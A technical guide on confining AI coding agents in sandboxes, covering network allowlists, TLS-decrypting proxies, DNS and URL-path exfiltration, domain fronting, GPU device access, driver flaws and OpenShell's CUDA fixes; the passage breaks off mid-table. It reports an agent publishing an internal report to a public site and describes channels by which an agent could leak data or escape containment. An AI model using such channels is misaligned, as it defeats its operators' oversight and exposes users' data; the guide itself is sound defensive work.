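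Refusals can also be hard to recognise. *Internet access*, a guide from E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, says the company's firewall must accept a connection before it can tell which site the program is trying to reach. A blocked connection can therefore look open from inside the sandbox, although nothing reaches the destination. Anyone testing a profile on E2B should check for a reply from the server, not just a successful connection.

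### What each kind of rule can distinguish

| The rule names | It can separate | It can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| A port | Web traffic from most mail or database traffic | One website from another |
| An address or range | One machine or private network from another | Sites that share an address |
| A host name | One named site from another | Downloads from uploads, or one user's account from another's |
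| A method and path | Reading from writing, or one project from another, if the service shows the difference there | Requests that differ only in their contents |
| A calling program | `curl` from `pip` | Different uses of the same program |

Port rules have the least overhead. Wang and Zheng use Landlock to enforce them in the kernel, which adds no delay to individual calls, but a rule that allows port 443 allows nearly every website. Address rules work with any protocol, and Tuttle recommends them for private networks and fixed infrastructure. They work poorly for public websites because a site's addresses change and many unrelated sites may share one. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to call OpenAI's address could also reach an attacker's endpoint through it.

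Host-name rules work only if the firewall can find a name in the traffic, which depends on the protocol. E2B can match names on ports 80 and 443 but not in QUIC, a newer web protocol that runs over UDP. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* can match names in encrypted web traffic and encrypted Postgres connections, but unencrypted traffic needs an address rule. Vercel applies address rules and name rules independently. If an author allows a wide address range so that the sandbox can reach one old database, code in the sandbox can contact any machine in that range directly, even if the machine's name isn't on the allowlist.

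Similar-looking rules can have opposite effects in different products. In Vercel's sandbox, a denied address range overrides an allow rule, while in E2B's an allow rule overrides a deny rule. An empty policy blocks all traffic at Vercel, but at E2B an update with empty settings clears every rule and leaves internet access open. Both companies start new sandboxes with open access, whereas OpenShell starts with none. Anyone who moves a profile between products should test that it still blocks the intended traffic.

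### Why a host name covers too much

Suppose the agent needs one library from GitHub, and the profile's author adds `github.com` to the list. The needed set N contains only that download, but the granted set G now contains a whole site where anyone can open an account, create a repository and post text. Docker, whose software runs containers, and Anthropic both warn that such a rule gives an agent a way to send data out. The rule also lets the agent read whatever strangers have posted on the site, which could include injected instructions.

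Keeping the user's GitHub password out of the sandbox stops the agent from changing the user's repositories, but injected instructions might supply a key to someone else's account, and a host-name rule that allows GitHub allows both accounts. For a similar reason, NVIDIA recommends its own routing for requests to model providers. If a profile lists a provider's host directly, the agent could use it with a stolen key or one written into a program. Data can also leave without an attacker. The agent in Anthropic's log began publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site, and a rule allowing that site would not have stopped it.

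Broad hosts are often on the allowlist because a preset includes them. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" setting that already allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries, and a "Locked Down" setting that allows nothing until the user adds it. The Balanced setting allows far more than most single tasks need, but it is understandable, since most coding tasks need several of those services and a user who is refused ten times in the first minute may turn the sandbox off.

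One remedy is to choose a narrower name. If the library's maintainers also publish it on a download server that hosts nothing else, the profile can list that server. Tuttle similarly suggests allowing one storage bucket (a named container for files in a cloud service) instead of the provider's whole network.

Access can also be temporary. In Tuttle's example, a sandbox starts with access to a package registry, loses it before any untrusted code runs, briefly gains access to an output destination and ends with no network access. This works well when installation and execution are separate stages. It's harder when an agent discovers halfway through a repair that it needs another library, because someone must restore access to the registry or let the agent fail.

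### Reading without writing

Web requests carry a method, which states the kind of operation. GET normally asks for data and POST normally submits it, so a proxy that can read requests can allow downloads from a site while refusing most uploads. The following rules, adapted from an example by NVIDIA, let an agent read through GitHub's programming interface and write to one repository:

```yaml
rules:
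  - allow: { method: GET,  path: "/**" }
  - allow: { method: POST, path: "/graphql" }
  - allow: { method: "*",  path: "/repos/example/shop/**" }
```

The second rule is very broad. GraphQL is a query language in which the request body specifies the operation, so reads and changes can both arrive as POST requests to the same path. A rule based on method and path can't distinguish them, and the agent may be able to change a repository other than `shop` through GraphQL. For interfaces like this, NVIDIA offers a separate GraphQL mode that checks the type and name of each operation. A key that is valid for only one repository is a useful second limit, because GitHub will then reject changes to other repositories even if the proxy's rules are too loose.

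Vercel's path and method conditions select which requests get special handling, such as an added key. They don't block anything by themselves, so a request that matches no condition still goes to the allowed host unchanged. To restrict a site to certain paths, the profile's author must add a final rule that answers every remaining request with an error.

Even a strict GET rule lets some data out, because the agent writes the path of each request and a pattern such as `/projects/shop/**` accepts any ending. The server receives that ending, and often logs it, even if the page doesn't exist. An API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service) is often a few dozen characters long, so it fits easily in one web address.

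The risk depends on who can see the requests at the other end. If the agent puts a customer's email address in a request to the company's own bug tracker, the address ends up in the company's logs, which is undesirable but rarely does serious harm. If strangers control the server, the same request gives them the address. GET-only rules are therefore most useful for hosts whose operators the user already trusts.

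An author can reduce the leak by narrowing the rule. If the rule permits only k complete addresses, the choice of address can carry at most log₂ k bits per request. A list of ten bug-report addresses therefore allows about 3.3 bits, whereas an open-ended path may accept thousands of characters. Headers, the extra fields sent with a request, can also carry text, so data can still leak if the rule fixes only the address.

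Complete lists are impractical for most services, but the rules in NVIDIA's OpenShell can also restrict query parameters, the named values at the end of a web address. NVIDIA's example allows downloads only if the version starts with `1.` or `2.`. When a request repeats a parameter, OpenShell requires every value to match, while Vercel accepts the request if any one value matches. OpenShell's approach is safer for a restriction because an agent can't satisfy the rule with one permitted value and then add one that isn't permitted.

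### What encryption hides from the proxy

All of these request rules work only if the proxy can read the request. HTTPS encrypts the method, path, headers and contents between `curl` and the server. The proxy can still see the host name that `curl` requests, which usually also appears unencrypted in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field at the start of the connection. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can therefore enforce only host-name rules, and it has to rely on the name the client supplies in both places.

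The declared name can be false. Large hosting services run many sites on the same machines, and each encrypted request contains a second host name that tells the server which site to use. In a technique called domain fronting, the two names differ, and some services deliver the request to the second site, which may not be on the allowlist. Vercel notes that many providers reject mismatched names and that the connection can reach only servers that answer for the allowed name. Within these limits, domain fronting can still make the reachable set R larger than the set of sites on the allowlist.

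Domain fronting is inherent only to proxies that leave HTTPS traffic encrypted, although Docker describes it as inherent to HTTPS proxying in general. Vercel's firewall can decrypt requests to a chosen site and replace the host name inside them with the allowed one. Without decryption, the best protection is to allow only names whose servers host nothing else.

To decrypt a connection, the proxy must impersonate the server. A client normally accepts a server only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed the server's certificate. The sandbox operator therefore creates a private authority and adds its certificate to the sandbox's trusted list. When `curl` connects to the bug tracker, the proxy presents a certificate for the tracker's host name, signed by the private authority. `curl` accepts it and sends the request, which the proxy decrypts and checks. The proxy then opens a second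 encrypted connection to the real tracker.

The authority's signing key has to stay outside the sandbox, because anyone who has it can impersonate any site to programs that trust the authority. OpenShell, Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) create a separate authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key is of little use against other sandboxes.

Decryption also causes practical problems. Programs keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places, so OpenShell sets six environment variables to cover the common ones. E2B warns that its authority can change when a paused sandbox resumes on another machine, and that a program that loaded the old certificate may then reject connections until it restarts. Some servers require the client to identify itself with a certificate, which doesn't work through a decrypting proxy. OpenShell can leave traffic to these servers encrypted, but then it can't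 apply request rules to that traffic.

A more serious drawback is that the proxy can read every password, key and private document in the traffic it decrypts, so a break-in at the proxy exposes all of them. Products differ in what they decrypt by default. OpenShell decrypts the encrypted connections it detects unless the profile exempts a host. Vercel decrypts only for sites whose rules require it, and Wang and Zheng's Sandlock decrypts only if the user turns decryption on. Vercel's default seems the most sensible for general use, because exposing a site's traffic to the proxy has little benefit when the site needs only a host-name rule.

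Apart from request rules, the main benefit of decrypting a site's traffic is that the proxy can add keys to the requests, as OpenShell's own routing does for the agent's model. Tuttle points out that every program in a sandbox can read a key stored there, and that anyone who copies the key can keep using it after the sandbox has stopped. A key added by the proxy can't leak that way. The agent can still do whatever the key allows through the proxy, so the key should have narrow rights.

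This arrangement depends on the proxy sending each key only to the right destination. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes did this. When a developer approved an add-on, the software recorded the approved destinations but didn't check them again on later runs. A malicious update to the add-on could therefore redirect a developer's key to an attacker's server, and the security logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026, but users should also review approvals they gave before then.

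An operator can keep keys outside the sandbox without decrypting the agent's traffic. In one setup Anthropic describes, Claude Code sends its model requests as plain text to a local proxy, which adds the key and encrypts the requests before forwarding them to the provider. For other services, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. Each tool takes work to build, but it can limit the agent to a few specific operations, whereas a host rule would allow access to the whole site.

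A check on the first connection cannot control what an approved server does afterwards. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported that researchers had found a certificate-handling flaw that let an agent in Vercel's sandbox pass data to an unapproved server through an approved one. Smalley also reported that Vercel had told the researchers it needed time to find a fix.

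### Name lookups as a separate channel

To connect to a named site without a proxy, a program must first look up the site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a server called a resolver, which may pass it on to the server responsible for that domain. The owner of a domain can therefore see names that other people look up within it. Since the program chooses the name, it can send data out by putting it in the name, even if the sandbox blocks every connection that might follow the lookup.

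Someone writing a policy can leave this channel open without noticing. Vercel warns that a policy with allowed address ranges but no allowed names lets the sandbox look up any name, even if the ranges cover only a private network. At E2B, allowing any host name also allows all traffic to Google's public resolver at 8.8.8.8, including traffic that has nothing to do with lookups. The resolver doesn't appear in the allowlist, and adding it to the denylist doesn't block it.

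The simplest remedy is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver. In Anthropic's container design, lookups fail inside the sandbox, so programs pass the host name to the proxy, which looks it up only after checking the allowlist. Vercel allows lookups but filters them with the same list of host names it uses for connections.

E2B users can set the list of permitted resolvers to empty and write the necessary names into `/etc/hosts`, which programs check before querying a resolver. These entries can use any public address, because E2B's firewall reads the requested name and finds the real server itself. Unless users also clear the sandbox's resolver settings, each lookup of an unlisted name will wait 20 to 40 seconds before failing.

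A host name can also start pointing to a different address after someone has approved it. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a site's owner makes its name point to an address inside the user's own network. A check of the name alone would not detect the change. One attractive target is the cloud provider's metadata service, which runs at a fixed internal address and can give a machine its cloud credentials.

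After checking the host name, OpenShell looks up its address and refuses any internal address that the profile hasn't authorised. The profile's author can permit a private address by listing its exact host name or address range. No entry can permit loopback addresses, which lead back to the same machine, or link-local addresses, which include the metadata service's.

Sandlock is stricter. It looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and pins the resulting address, so later DNS changes have no effect. Wang and Zheng exclude wildcards such as `*.example.com` because Sandlock can't look up every name they might match. Pinning suits the short commands that Sandlock mostly runs, but in a session that lasts all day, a legitimate service may move to a new address and become unreachable until someone restarts the sandbox. Pinning also can't distinguish between sites that share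 an address, so it complements checks on individual requests but can't replace them.

### Rules for particular programs

The bug tracker rule in the OpenShell profile allows only `/usr/bin/curl` to connect, so the proxy refuses a script that opens its own connection to the tracker. To identify the caller, the proxy queries the kernel for the program file that the process is running. It also checks the processes that started the caller and, for scripts, reads the command line. On first use, the proxy records a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, and refuses the connection if the file later changes.

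The command line is necessary because many tools are scripts. When `pip` runs as a Python script, for example, the kernel reports the Python interpreter as the running file. The command line shows which script the interpreter was given, but whoever starts the process chooses that text, so it is weaker evidence than the kernel's record of the file.

These checks can establish which program file is running, but the profile's author has to judge what the program might do. `curl` sends whatever the agent asks it to, so naming it in a rule doesn't restrict the content of requests. A rule that names the Python interpreter is even broader. Even a specialised program may load settings, plug-ins or shared libraries that change its behaviour without changing its main file or that file's hash.

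The hash check also relies on the file having been genuine when the proxy first hashed it. This is a reasonable assumption for `/usr/bin/curl` if `/usr` is read-only, but less so for a file in a directory where the agent can write. NVIDIA allows patterns in the program list and warns that one broad enough to cover the whole file tree defeats the purpose. One of its examples of a narrow pattern, `/sandbox/.vscode-server/**`, covers a directory that is writable under the default profile. An agent could put a new program there, and the proxy would have no earlier hash to compare it with. Where possible, the profile's author should list individual programs in read-only directories, or make the tool's own directory read-only before the agent starts.

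Program rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes and careless software. If only `pip` may contact the package registry, a test script that unexpectedly tries to download something is blocked, and the log records the script's program and the destination. Protection against an agent that is trying to send data out depends mainly on the rules for hosts and requests, because the agent can usually run the permitted program itself.

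## Device allowlists and what access to a GPU exposes

Linux presents a graphics processor (GPU) as a set of special files, so a profile can grant access to it in a few lines. Suppose the agent repairing the web shop now has to speed up the shop's recommendation model, which runs on an NVIDIA card. The profile's author adds `/dev/nvidia0` to the writable paths, next to `/dev/null`. The new entry looks like the one for `/dev/null`, which only discards data, but it connects the agent to a large, complicated driver inside the kernel.

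### One entry, hundreds of commands

A device node contains no data. It records a type and a pair of numbers, which the kernel uses to find the driver when a program opens the node. Reading and writing are enough for a simple device that handles a stream of bytes. A GPU also has to reserve memory, create queues of work and report errors. Programs request these operations through `ioctl`, the general-purpose system call that carries device-specific commands:

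```text
gpu = open("/dev/nvidia0", read_write)
ioctl(gpu, command_number, address_of_parameters)
```

Permission to open `/dev/nvidia0` exposes much more than write permission on an ordinary file, which only lets an agent change that file. The agent can call hundreds of driver commands with parameters it chooses, and the driver runs them with kernel privileges. If one command mishandles its parameters, the agent may be able to change kernel memory, and then no Landlock rule or system-call filter can be relied on. Adding this one line to the granted set G may therefore expand the reachable set R to the whole machine.

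These commands are also hard to filter. NVIDIA's driver puts most of them behind a few `ioctl` numbers, and the operation is specified in a structure in memory, which a seccomp filter can't read. Once a program has set up a queue, it usually writes its work into memory that the card reads directly, without a system call, so the kernel can refuse a set-up step but can't check the individual computations.

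### The nodes a CUDA program opens

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its cards. An ordinary CUDA program needs three kinds of node, and the driver creates several more:

| Node | Purpose | Needed for ordinary CUDA work? |
|---|---|---|
| `/dev/nvidiactl` | Finding the cards and starting a session with the driver | Yes |
| `/dev/nvidia0`, `/dev/nvidia1` and so on | Commands for one particular card | Yes, for each card in use |
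| `/dev/nvidia-uvm` | Managing memory that the processor and the GPU share | Yes |
| `/dev/nvidia-uvm-tools` | Profiling and debugging that memory | Usually not |
| `/dev/nvidia-modeset` | Display settings | No |
| `/dev/nvidia-caps/*` | Mainly access to partitions of a card | Only on a partitioned card |

Compute programs on AMD cards use `/dev/kfd`, which all the cards share, and a separate render node for each card, such as `/dev/dri/renderD128`. A profile can limit a program to one AMD card by listing `/dev/kfd` and only that card's render node. On either make of card, the program also needs some ordinary files and memory rights.

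Profiles often grant more device nodes than the task needs. *Targeted device passthrough*, a design document for agent-sandbox, describes an extreme case. The tool, which runs coding agents inside bubblewrap, used to offer either no GPU or the host's entire `/dev` directory. That directory includes the user's terminals, and on kernels older than 6.2 a sandboxed process could use them to inject keystrokes into the user's other windows. A computing cluster at Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre, ran such a kernel, so its users could not give an agent a GPU without exposing their terminals.

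The new design lists individual device nodes. An administrator can also set a blocklist, which users can extend but not shorten. The default blocklist covers raw disks, physical memory and terminals. However, the list of permitted nodes begins with the pattern `/dev/nvidia*`, which matches every card as well as the profiling and display nodes named on the lines below it. Deleting the `/dev/nvidia-modeset` line therefore has no effect, and on a machine with eight cards, an agent that needs one gets access to all eight. Listing `/dev/nvidia0`, `/dev/nvidiactl` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` instead would suit most single-card tasks better.

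### Where a profile can narrow the grant

| What the program does | What can refuse it |
|---|---|
| Opens `/dev/nvidia0` | File permissions, container device rules and Landlock's path rules |
| Calls `ioctl` on the open node | Landlock's device right, for all driver commands together, or seccomp, by command number |
| Names an operation in the parameters | Software that copies and checks the parameters first, such as gVisor |
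| Sends work through shared memory | No check on the host, though the card's memory protection limits what the work can touch |

File permissions can limit how long the agent has access to the GPU. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a setup in which a coding agent runs under its own account in a container. The launcher gives that account read and write access to the NVIDIA device nodes at the start of a session and removes it at the end. This reduces exposure between sessions, but Linux checks these permissions only when a program opens a node. A process that still has a node open after the session ends keeps its access, so the launcher should also stop every process the agent started. NVIDIA's driver also lets any account open its nodes by default, so the session grant restricts nothing until an administrator tightens those permissions.

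Containers add a check based on device numbers instead of names. For each container, the kernel keeps rules for which devices its processes may read, write or create nodes for. A rule for character device 195:0, for example, covers the first NVIDIA card even if a process opens it through a second node with another name. Like file permissions, this check applies when a program opens the device and doesn't restrict the commands the program sends afterwards.

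Since version 5, Landlock has had an access right for device commands. If a ruleset handles this right but doesn't grant it for a node, a program can still open the node, but the kernel allows only a few generic commands and refuses all the driver's own. The right can't be granted for individual commands, so a CUDA program needs all of them allowed on the GPU's nodes. The right is more useful for other devices. If a profile allows access to a broad directory such as `/dev`, it can grant the right only on the GPU's nodes, so that the agent can't send driver commands to a disk or camera that its account can open. As with ordinary files, the limit doesn't cover nodes that were already open when the launcher applied it.

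Seccomp can restrict access further by permitting only certain `ioctl` numbers. But the filter receives only a small integer for the open device, which doesn't show whether the device is a GPU or a terminal. Permitting a number for the GPU therefore permits it on every device the agent has open. With NVIDIA's driver, one number can also cover many operations, so a useful filter has to read the parameters.

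### gVisor's list of permitted commands

gVisor, the user-space kernel, has a component called nvproxy that does this for NVIDIA cards. gVisor's *GPU Support*, as it stood in January 2026, explains the design. The program inside the sandbox runs unmodified, and gVisor handles each of its GPU commands roughly like this:

```text
program calls ioctl(node, command, parameters)

if the command is not supported for this driver version:  refuse
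copy the parameters into gVisor's own memory
translate any addresses and open-file numbers in them
send the command to the NVIDIA driver on the host
return the result to the program
```

Working from a copy avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use race. gVisor itself also runs under a seccomp filter, so even if an agent took over the gVisor process, it could send the host driver only the `ioctl` calls on the permitted list.

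The sandbox contains only the three kinds of device node that CUDA needs, and not those for display or for controlling partitions. gVisor also limits driver capabilities, which determine the NVIDIA libraries and tools available in the container. By default it allows only `compute`, for CUDA, and `utility`, for tools that monitor the card. An operator must explicitly allow `graphics` or `video`, because each gives the sandbox access to more of the host driver.

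gVisor's developers compiled the list of permitted commands by running a large number of GPU workloads and recording what they used. They kept it short mainly to reduce maintenance, and the smaller attack surface is a useful side effect. The list approximates the combined needs of many programs, so it still grants any one program commands it never uses. An unusual program may need a command that none of the tested workloads did, and then it fails. gVisor provides a tool that shows which commands are missing, but adding one requires a change to gVisor, not a line in a profile.

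The list also depends on the exact driver version. NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep its parameter structures the same between releases, and gVisor relies on the position of the addresses it must translate in each structure. If a field moved, gVisor could translate the wrong field. The installed driver must therefore exactly match a version gVisor supports, and the supported range follows the drivers available on Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's hosted service for running containers.

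When NVIDIA fixes a driver flaw, an operator who uses gVisor may have to wait to install the fixed driver until a gVisor release supports it. Winninger mentions this lag as a drawback and describes nvproxy as experimental. An override makes gVisor treat an unknown driver as a known one, but the developers don't officially support it and reject bug reports from people who use it.

gVisor is candid about the remaining risk. It forwards permitted commands to the real driver with little intervention, so a flaw in one of those commands is just as exploitable from inside the sandbox. It doesn't check the buffers used for direct memory access (DMA), through which the card reads and writes memory without involving the processor. It also adds no isolation in the hardware beyond what NVIDIA's driver has configured. A flaw in display code would probably be out of the agent's reach, while a flaw in memory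 allocation, which every CUDA program uses, would not.

The developers therefore say that driver updates are necessary with or without gVisor. gVisor still protects against flaws in the rest of the Linux kernel, because it answers the program's other system calls itself. It slows most GPU work only negligibly, since the heavy computation happens on the card. So gVisor is a sensible addition for an agent that runs unfamiliar GPU code, provided the operator can keep the driver and gVisor up to date together.

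### Flaws in NVIDIA's drivers and container toolkit

Driver flaws are common enough that operators should plan for them. NVIDIA fixed 14 in its May 2026 update, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. Its September 30 bulletin listed 114. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) attributes 98 of those to the GPU display driver, with 63 rated high severity and 35 medium. These totals include Windows flaws, and the increase may reflect more searching for flaws rather than worse code.

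The conditions for exploiting a flaw matter more than the totals. The worst of the May flaws is a use-after-free, in which the driver continues to use memory it has already released. According to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), a copy of the public record, an attacker needs only local access and low privileges to exploit it, with no action by another user. An agent confined to an unprivileged account with GPU access meets those conditions.

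The December flaw fits the same pattern. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, reports that the driver checked permissions incorrectly, so an ordinary user with access to the GPU's device interfaces could change memory that the host shares as read-only. An engineer at Modal, which rents out GPU computing, found the flaw. Schock also notes that researchers published two other flaws in NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules in November.

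Before a container's program starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit sets up GPU access by running small programs, called hooks, with elevated rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in how the toolkit handled these hooks, which let a malicious container image gain root on the host. A narrow device list would not have helped, because the flaw was in the software that sets up the container. The main risk is to services that run images from strangers, or to agents that can choose which image to start. BeyondMachines also covers the fix.

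The table gives the fixes for the toolkit flaw and the two driver flaws just described, and each flaw's severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Where | Severity | Fixed in | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-23266 | Container toolkit | 9.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8, GPU Operator 25.3.1 | Wiz, BeyondMachines |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-24187 | Linux driver | 8.8 | 535.309.01, 580.159.03, 595.71.05 | cve.yack.one |
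| December 2026 | CVE-2026-65152 | Linux driver | 8.8 | 580.196.11, 595.112.13, 620.73.04 | Schock |

When NVIDIA fixed an earlier group of driver flaws in 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks that used them. On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, announced that an attacker had exploited an NVIDIA driver flaw. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker broke into a container and then reached the hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The first attempt came on November 29.

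ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud found traces of outside communication involving some customers' machines but had not confirmed any theft of personal data. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that the company hasn't named the flaw or the driver version, so it is unclear whether an up-to-date driver would have prevented the breach. The case shows that attackers have used GPU driver flaws against working systems.

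An operator with many machines can't update them all at once. After the May bulletin, OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, told its sites to start with shared GPU machines and those that run untrusted workloads. A machine running agents on code from the internet belongs in that group even if it has only one user. Schock notes that even after the new driver is installed, the old one stays in use until someone reloads the kernel module or restarts the machine, which usually interrupts whatever is running on the card.

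### Sharing one GPU

Operators often let several users share a GPU because GPUs are expensive and many jobs leave them partly idle. In the simplest arrangement, programs take turns, and the driver gives each a separate map of the GPU's memory. Normally no program can read another's data, but this depends on the driver being correct. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 7.8, that could give a user improper access to GPU resources. Even without a flaw, one user can use up the GPU's memory or slow the others down, and delays can reveal something about what the others are doing.

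An attacker can also corrupt the card's memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so intensively that bits change in neighbouring cells. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers gained root on the host this way, despite the card's error-correcting memory. In a related attack called GPUBreach, an unprivileged process corrupts the tables that separate programs' memory on the card and then exploits bugs in the driver, according to a co-author's LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News. A command list offers little protection against this corruption, because the memory accesses that cause it are part of ordinary GPU computation. Fixing the driver bugs can still stop the attacker from reaching the host from the card.

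Some data-centre cards can be split into up to seven partitions, a feature NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each partition has its own processing units and its own share of memory and cache, so tenants interfere with each other much less and have fewer ways to learn about each other from timing. But containers on different partitions still send commands to the same driver in the same kernel, so MIG does little to protect against flaws in that driver. MIG is also awkward to combine with gVisor, which doesn't support the device nodes that control access to partitions.

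With NVIDIA's vGPU software, each tenant has a virtual machine with a virtual card and its own copy of the driver. A program on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager, divides the real card among them and becomes the new point of attack. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a memory error in this manager that a malicious virtual machine could trigger. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Vulnerabilities Allows Code Execution and Privilege Escalation* covers the January 2026 fixes, including one for CVE-2025-33220, another route from a guest to the hypervisor. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the worst flaw in the September bulletin, CVE-2026-47574, was also in the Linux version of the manager and had a severity of 9.9.

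Passthrough gives a whole card to one virtual machine, which removes both the shared driver and the manager. The virtual machine's own kernel runs the NVIDIA driver, and the host doesn't use its driver for that card. An agent that exploits a driver flaw gains control of the virtual machine, but needs another flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach the host. The host must also use an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that limits which memory the card can access, because otherwise the card could read and write the host's memory directly. Before another tenant uses the card, the provider has to reset it and clear its memory.

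The main drawback of passthrough is that nothing else can use the card while a virtual machine has it. This is a problem on a laptop, where the developer may want the GPU for other programs. Winninger uses a virtual machine when full isolation is practical and a container when both the user and the agent need the GPU. The laptop's consumer card supports neither MIG nor vGPU, so in the container setup Winninger accepts the risk that an agent could compromise the driver. That is defensible for one developer who watches the agent and updates the driver promptly. A company that runs strangers' agents has much more to lose from one driver flaw and should generally pay for whole cards.

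## What a CUDA program needs besides the GPU

With the right device nodes on its allowlist, the agent speeding up the web shop's recommendation model can open the GPU and send it commands. Its CUDA program may still stop during start-up with error 304. Two reports from OpenShell's public repository trace this error to refusals that don't involve device nodes. The first attributes it to a file rule and the second, with weaker evidence, to the system-call filter.

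### Thread names under `/proc`

The Linux kernel generates the files in `/proc` on request rather than storing them on disk. Each process has a numbered directory there, with a file called `comm` for each thread that contains the thread's name. CUDA writes to these files as it starts. The names are mostly for debugging, but CUDA fails to start if it can't write them.

The sample profile in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* lists `/proc` as read-only, which suits most programs. When a user requests a GPU, OpenShell adds a built-in set of paths to the profile, including `/proc` as writable. But OpenShell skipped the writable entry if the profile already listed `/proc` as read-only, so CUDA stopped working when a later change put explicit read-only paths in the default profile.

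Evan Lezar, an NVIDIA engineer, worked on the repair in May 2026. An early version, by elezar (2026), in *fix(sandbox): restore GPU filesystem baseline*, describes a prototype with a very narrow rule. It allowed writing only under `/proc/self/task`, where `/proc/self` is a link that leads each process to its own directory. The test still failed with error 304, because Landlock attaches a rule to the directory that the link leads to when the launcher adds the rule. With made-up process numbers, the result looks like this:

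```text
launcher adds a rule for /proc/self/task, which is /proc/412/task

shell script, process 412:  writes under /proc/412/task   allowed
CUDA program, process 413:  writes under /proc/413/task   refused
```

The launcher can't add a rule for process 413 in advance because that process's `/proc` directory doesn't exist yet. Landlock also can't express a rule for "the calling process's own entry". Lezar therefore proposed allowing writes to existing files anywhere under `/proc`, but only in sandboxes with a GPU. The basic CUDA test then passed.

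On June 3, OpenShell adopted a broader and simpler rule in the final version, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026). A GPU request always makes all of `/proc` read-write, even if the profile lists it as read-only, and OpenShell logs the change. Lezar explained that the earlier attempts had tried to detect the user's intent without enough information. A read-only entry for `/proc` might be a deliberate restriction or just a line copied from the default profile, and the software can't distinguish the two. Lezar left an explicit setting for this to later work.

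### What a writable `/proc` exposes

A CUDA program needs a few thread-name files under `/proc`, but the profile grants access to everything there. That includes kernel settings that affect the whole machine. For each process, it also includes a file that influences how soon the kernel kills the process when memory runs out, and another, `mem`, that gives access to the process's memory.

Ordinary Unix permissions still keep most of this out of the agent's reach. The machine-wide settings belong to root, and OpenShell runs the agent without root or any Linux capabilities. Containers also usually mount those settings read-only and show only their own processes in `/proc`. Even through the `comm` files, the kernel lets a process rename only its own threads.

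Cloudflare's *Diving into /proc/[pid]/mem* describes a separate permission check when a program opens a process's memory file, similar to the check for attaching a debugger. Landlock's ban on debugging unconfined processes still applies.

The protection is weaker between processes inside the same sandbox. OpenShell's seccomp filter blocks the system calls designed for debugging another process or changing its memory, but it can't filter file opens by name, so it doesn't stop a process from opening another's `mem` file in `/proc`. When `/proc` was read-only, Landlock blocked opening that file for writing. Now that `/proc` is writable, only the kernel's debugging check remains, and it may allow one of the agent's processes to change another's memory.

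Letting one process alter another usually gains the agent nothing, since all its processes have the same rights. It matters more if the profile reserves a network destination for one program, because another process might alter that program and use its access. Administrators can reduce the risk with Yama, a kernel feature that limits which processes may debug others, though a strict setting also stops developers from using debuggers normally.

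The final rule is only slightly riskier than the one Lezar first proposed. Its full read-write access includes permission to create and delete files, but the kernel doesn't let programs do either in `/proc`. More importantly, the final rule overrides a restriction the user may have intended.

### Files that exist only in memory

The second case is `memfd_create`, a system call that creates a file in memory with no path. Programs use these files to share data, but the files can also hold a program, and Landlock's path rules can't cover them. OpenShell has blocked the call since April 2, 2026. *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026) proposed the block and described the call as having "no legitimate use" in the sandbox.

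A user later reported in OpenShell's issue tracker that a rendering program failed with error 304 on an RTX 5080 card. The same program worked in the same container when started outside OpenShell's process sandbox. Turning off Landlock didn't help, which suggested that the system-call filter was the cause. The user then called `memfd_create` directly and found that OpenShell blocked it inside the process sandbox, though it succeeded outside. That result casts doubt on johntmyers's statement that Docker's default filter blocks the call too.

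These tests don't quite establish the root cause that the report describes as confirmed, because the filter blocks about twenty calls and the user had not yet tried a build that unblocked only `memfd_create`. Lezar's basic CUDA test had also passed inside OpenShell in late May, apparently with the block in place. Whether CUDA needs the call may therefore depend on the program or driver version.

Other evidence does support the user's diagnosis. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, confines the browser's graphics process with its own seccomp filter. The 2025 version allowed `memfd_create` unconditionally, as a temporary fix for a crash. A 2026 copy allows it with restrictions, and a comment there says that only NVIDIA drivers seem to use it. According to an Android filter, an Intel graphics driver also uses the call internally.

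The user proposed three repairs, in this order of preference:

| Repair | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the call only with a flag that makes the file non-executable | Still blocks programs started from memory | Needs Linux 6.3 or later, and fails if the driver doesn't set the flag |
| Allow the call whenever the user requests a GPU | Works with any driver | Gives every GPU sandbox executable memory files |
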